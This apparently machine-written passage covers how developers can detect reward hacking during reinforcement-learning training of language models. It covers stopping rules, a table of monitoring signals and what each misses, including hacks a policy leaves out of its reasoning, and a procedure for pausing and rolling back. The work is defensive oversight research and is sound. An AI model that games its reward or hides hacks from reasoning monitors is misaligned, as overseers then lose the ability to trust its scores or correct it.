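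Once the developer has a trustworthy score, they can use a simple rule to decide when to stop. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes ending a run when its evaluation score falls at two checks in a row, and keeping the best checkpoint. In simulations, this rule stopped 99.3% of the runs with reward hacking and 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule based on the training loss levelling off stopped only 38.3% of the hacked runs but 24.7% of the healthy ones. Checking after every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned compute, while checking after every 30% saved less than 1%.

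Deciding when to stop was easy in the simulated runs because 60% of them peaked and clearly declined while the rest kept improving. Real scores often level off, and then chance alone can produce the two falls in a row that trigger the rule. If a run is completely flat and each check has independent random error, there is a 77% chance of this happening within ten checks. Stopping a flat run does little harm, but the same noise could also stop a run that is still improving slowly. A safer rule also requires the score to fall below its previous best by more than chance would explain.

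Each signal has different blind spots. The costs below are for one check of 300 prompts.

| Signal | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward on new prompts | Very low | Every error the training scorer makes |
| KL divergence | Very low | Harmful habits that need little drift |
| Self-internalisation gap | 3,000 answers, each scored twice by the policy | Faults in the rubric |
| A model that reads the reasoning | 300 readings by a cheaper model | Hacks the policy doesn't mention |
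| Panel with the rubric, including the exploitation rate | 900 gradings by frontier models | Faults in the rubric and errors the judges share |
| Panel without the rubric | 1,800 comparisons, with each pair shown in both orders | Errors the judges can't recognise |
| Verifier's score on saved failures | Labels paid for once | New kinds of failure |
| Human experts | Highest | Rare failures: 100 answers have a 37% chance of containing none of a hack that occurs 1% of the time |

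A developer could combine them as follows:

1. Before training, measure every signal on the starting policy. Repeat the checks to learn how much each score varies by chance, and save labelled examples of each kind of failure.

2. During training, check the cheap signals every 25 steps and the panel every 50, with and without the rubric. Check more often as the run approaches its KL budget or the step at which an earlier forecast expects hacking to take over.

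3. Pause if the panel's score is clearly below its best at two checks in a row, or if the judges without the rubric begin to prefer an earlier checkpoint. Pause as well if the panel's score has stayed flat for several checks while the training reward has kept rising.

4. Have people compare answers from the best and latest checkpoints on new prompts. New prompts matter because the checkpoint with the best score out of 20 may partly have been lucky. If people prefer the latest one, correct the evaluator and let training continue.

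5. If they prefer the earlier checkpoint, return to it. Before training any further, change the reward, for example by using a stronger verifier or adding criteria that penalise false claims. Resuming with the old reward would probably lead to the same decline.
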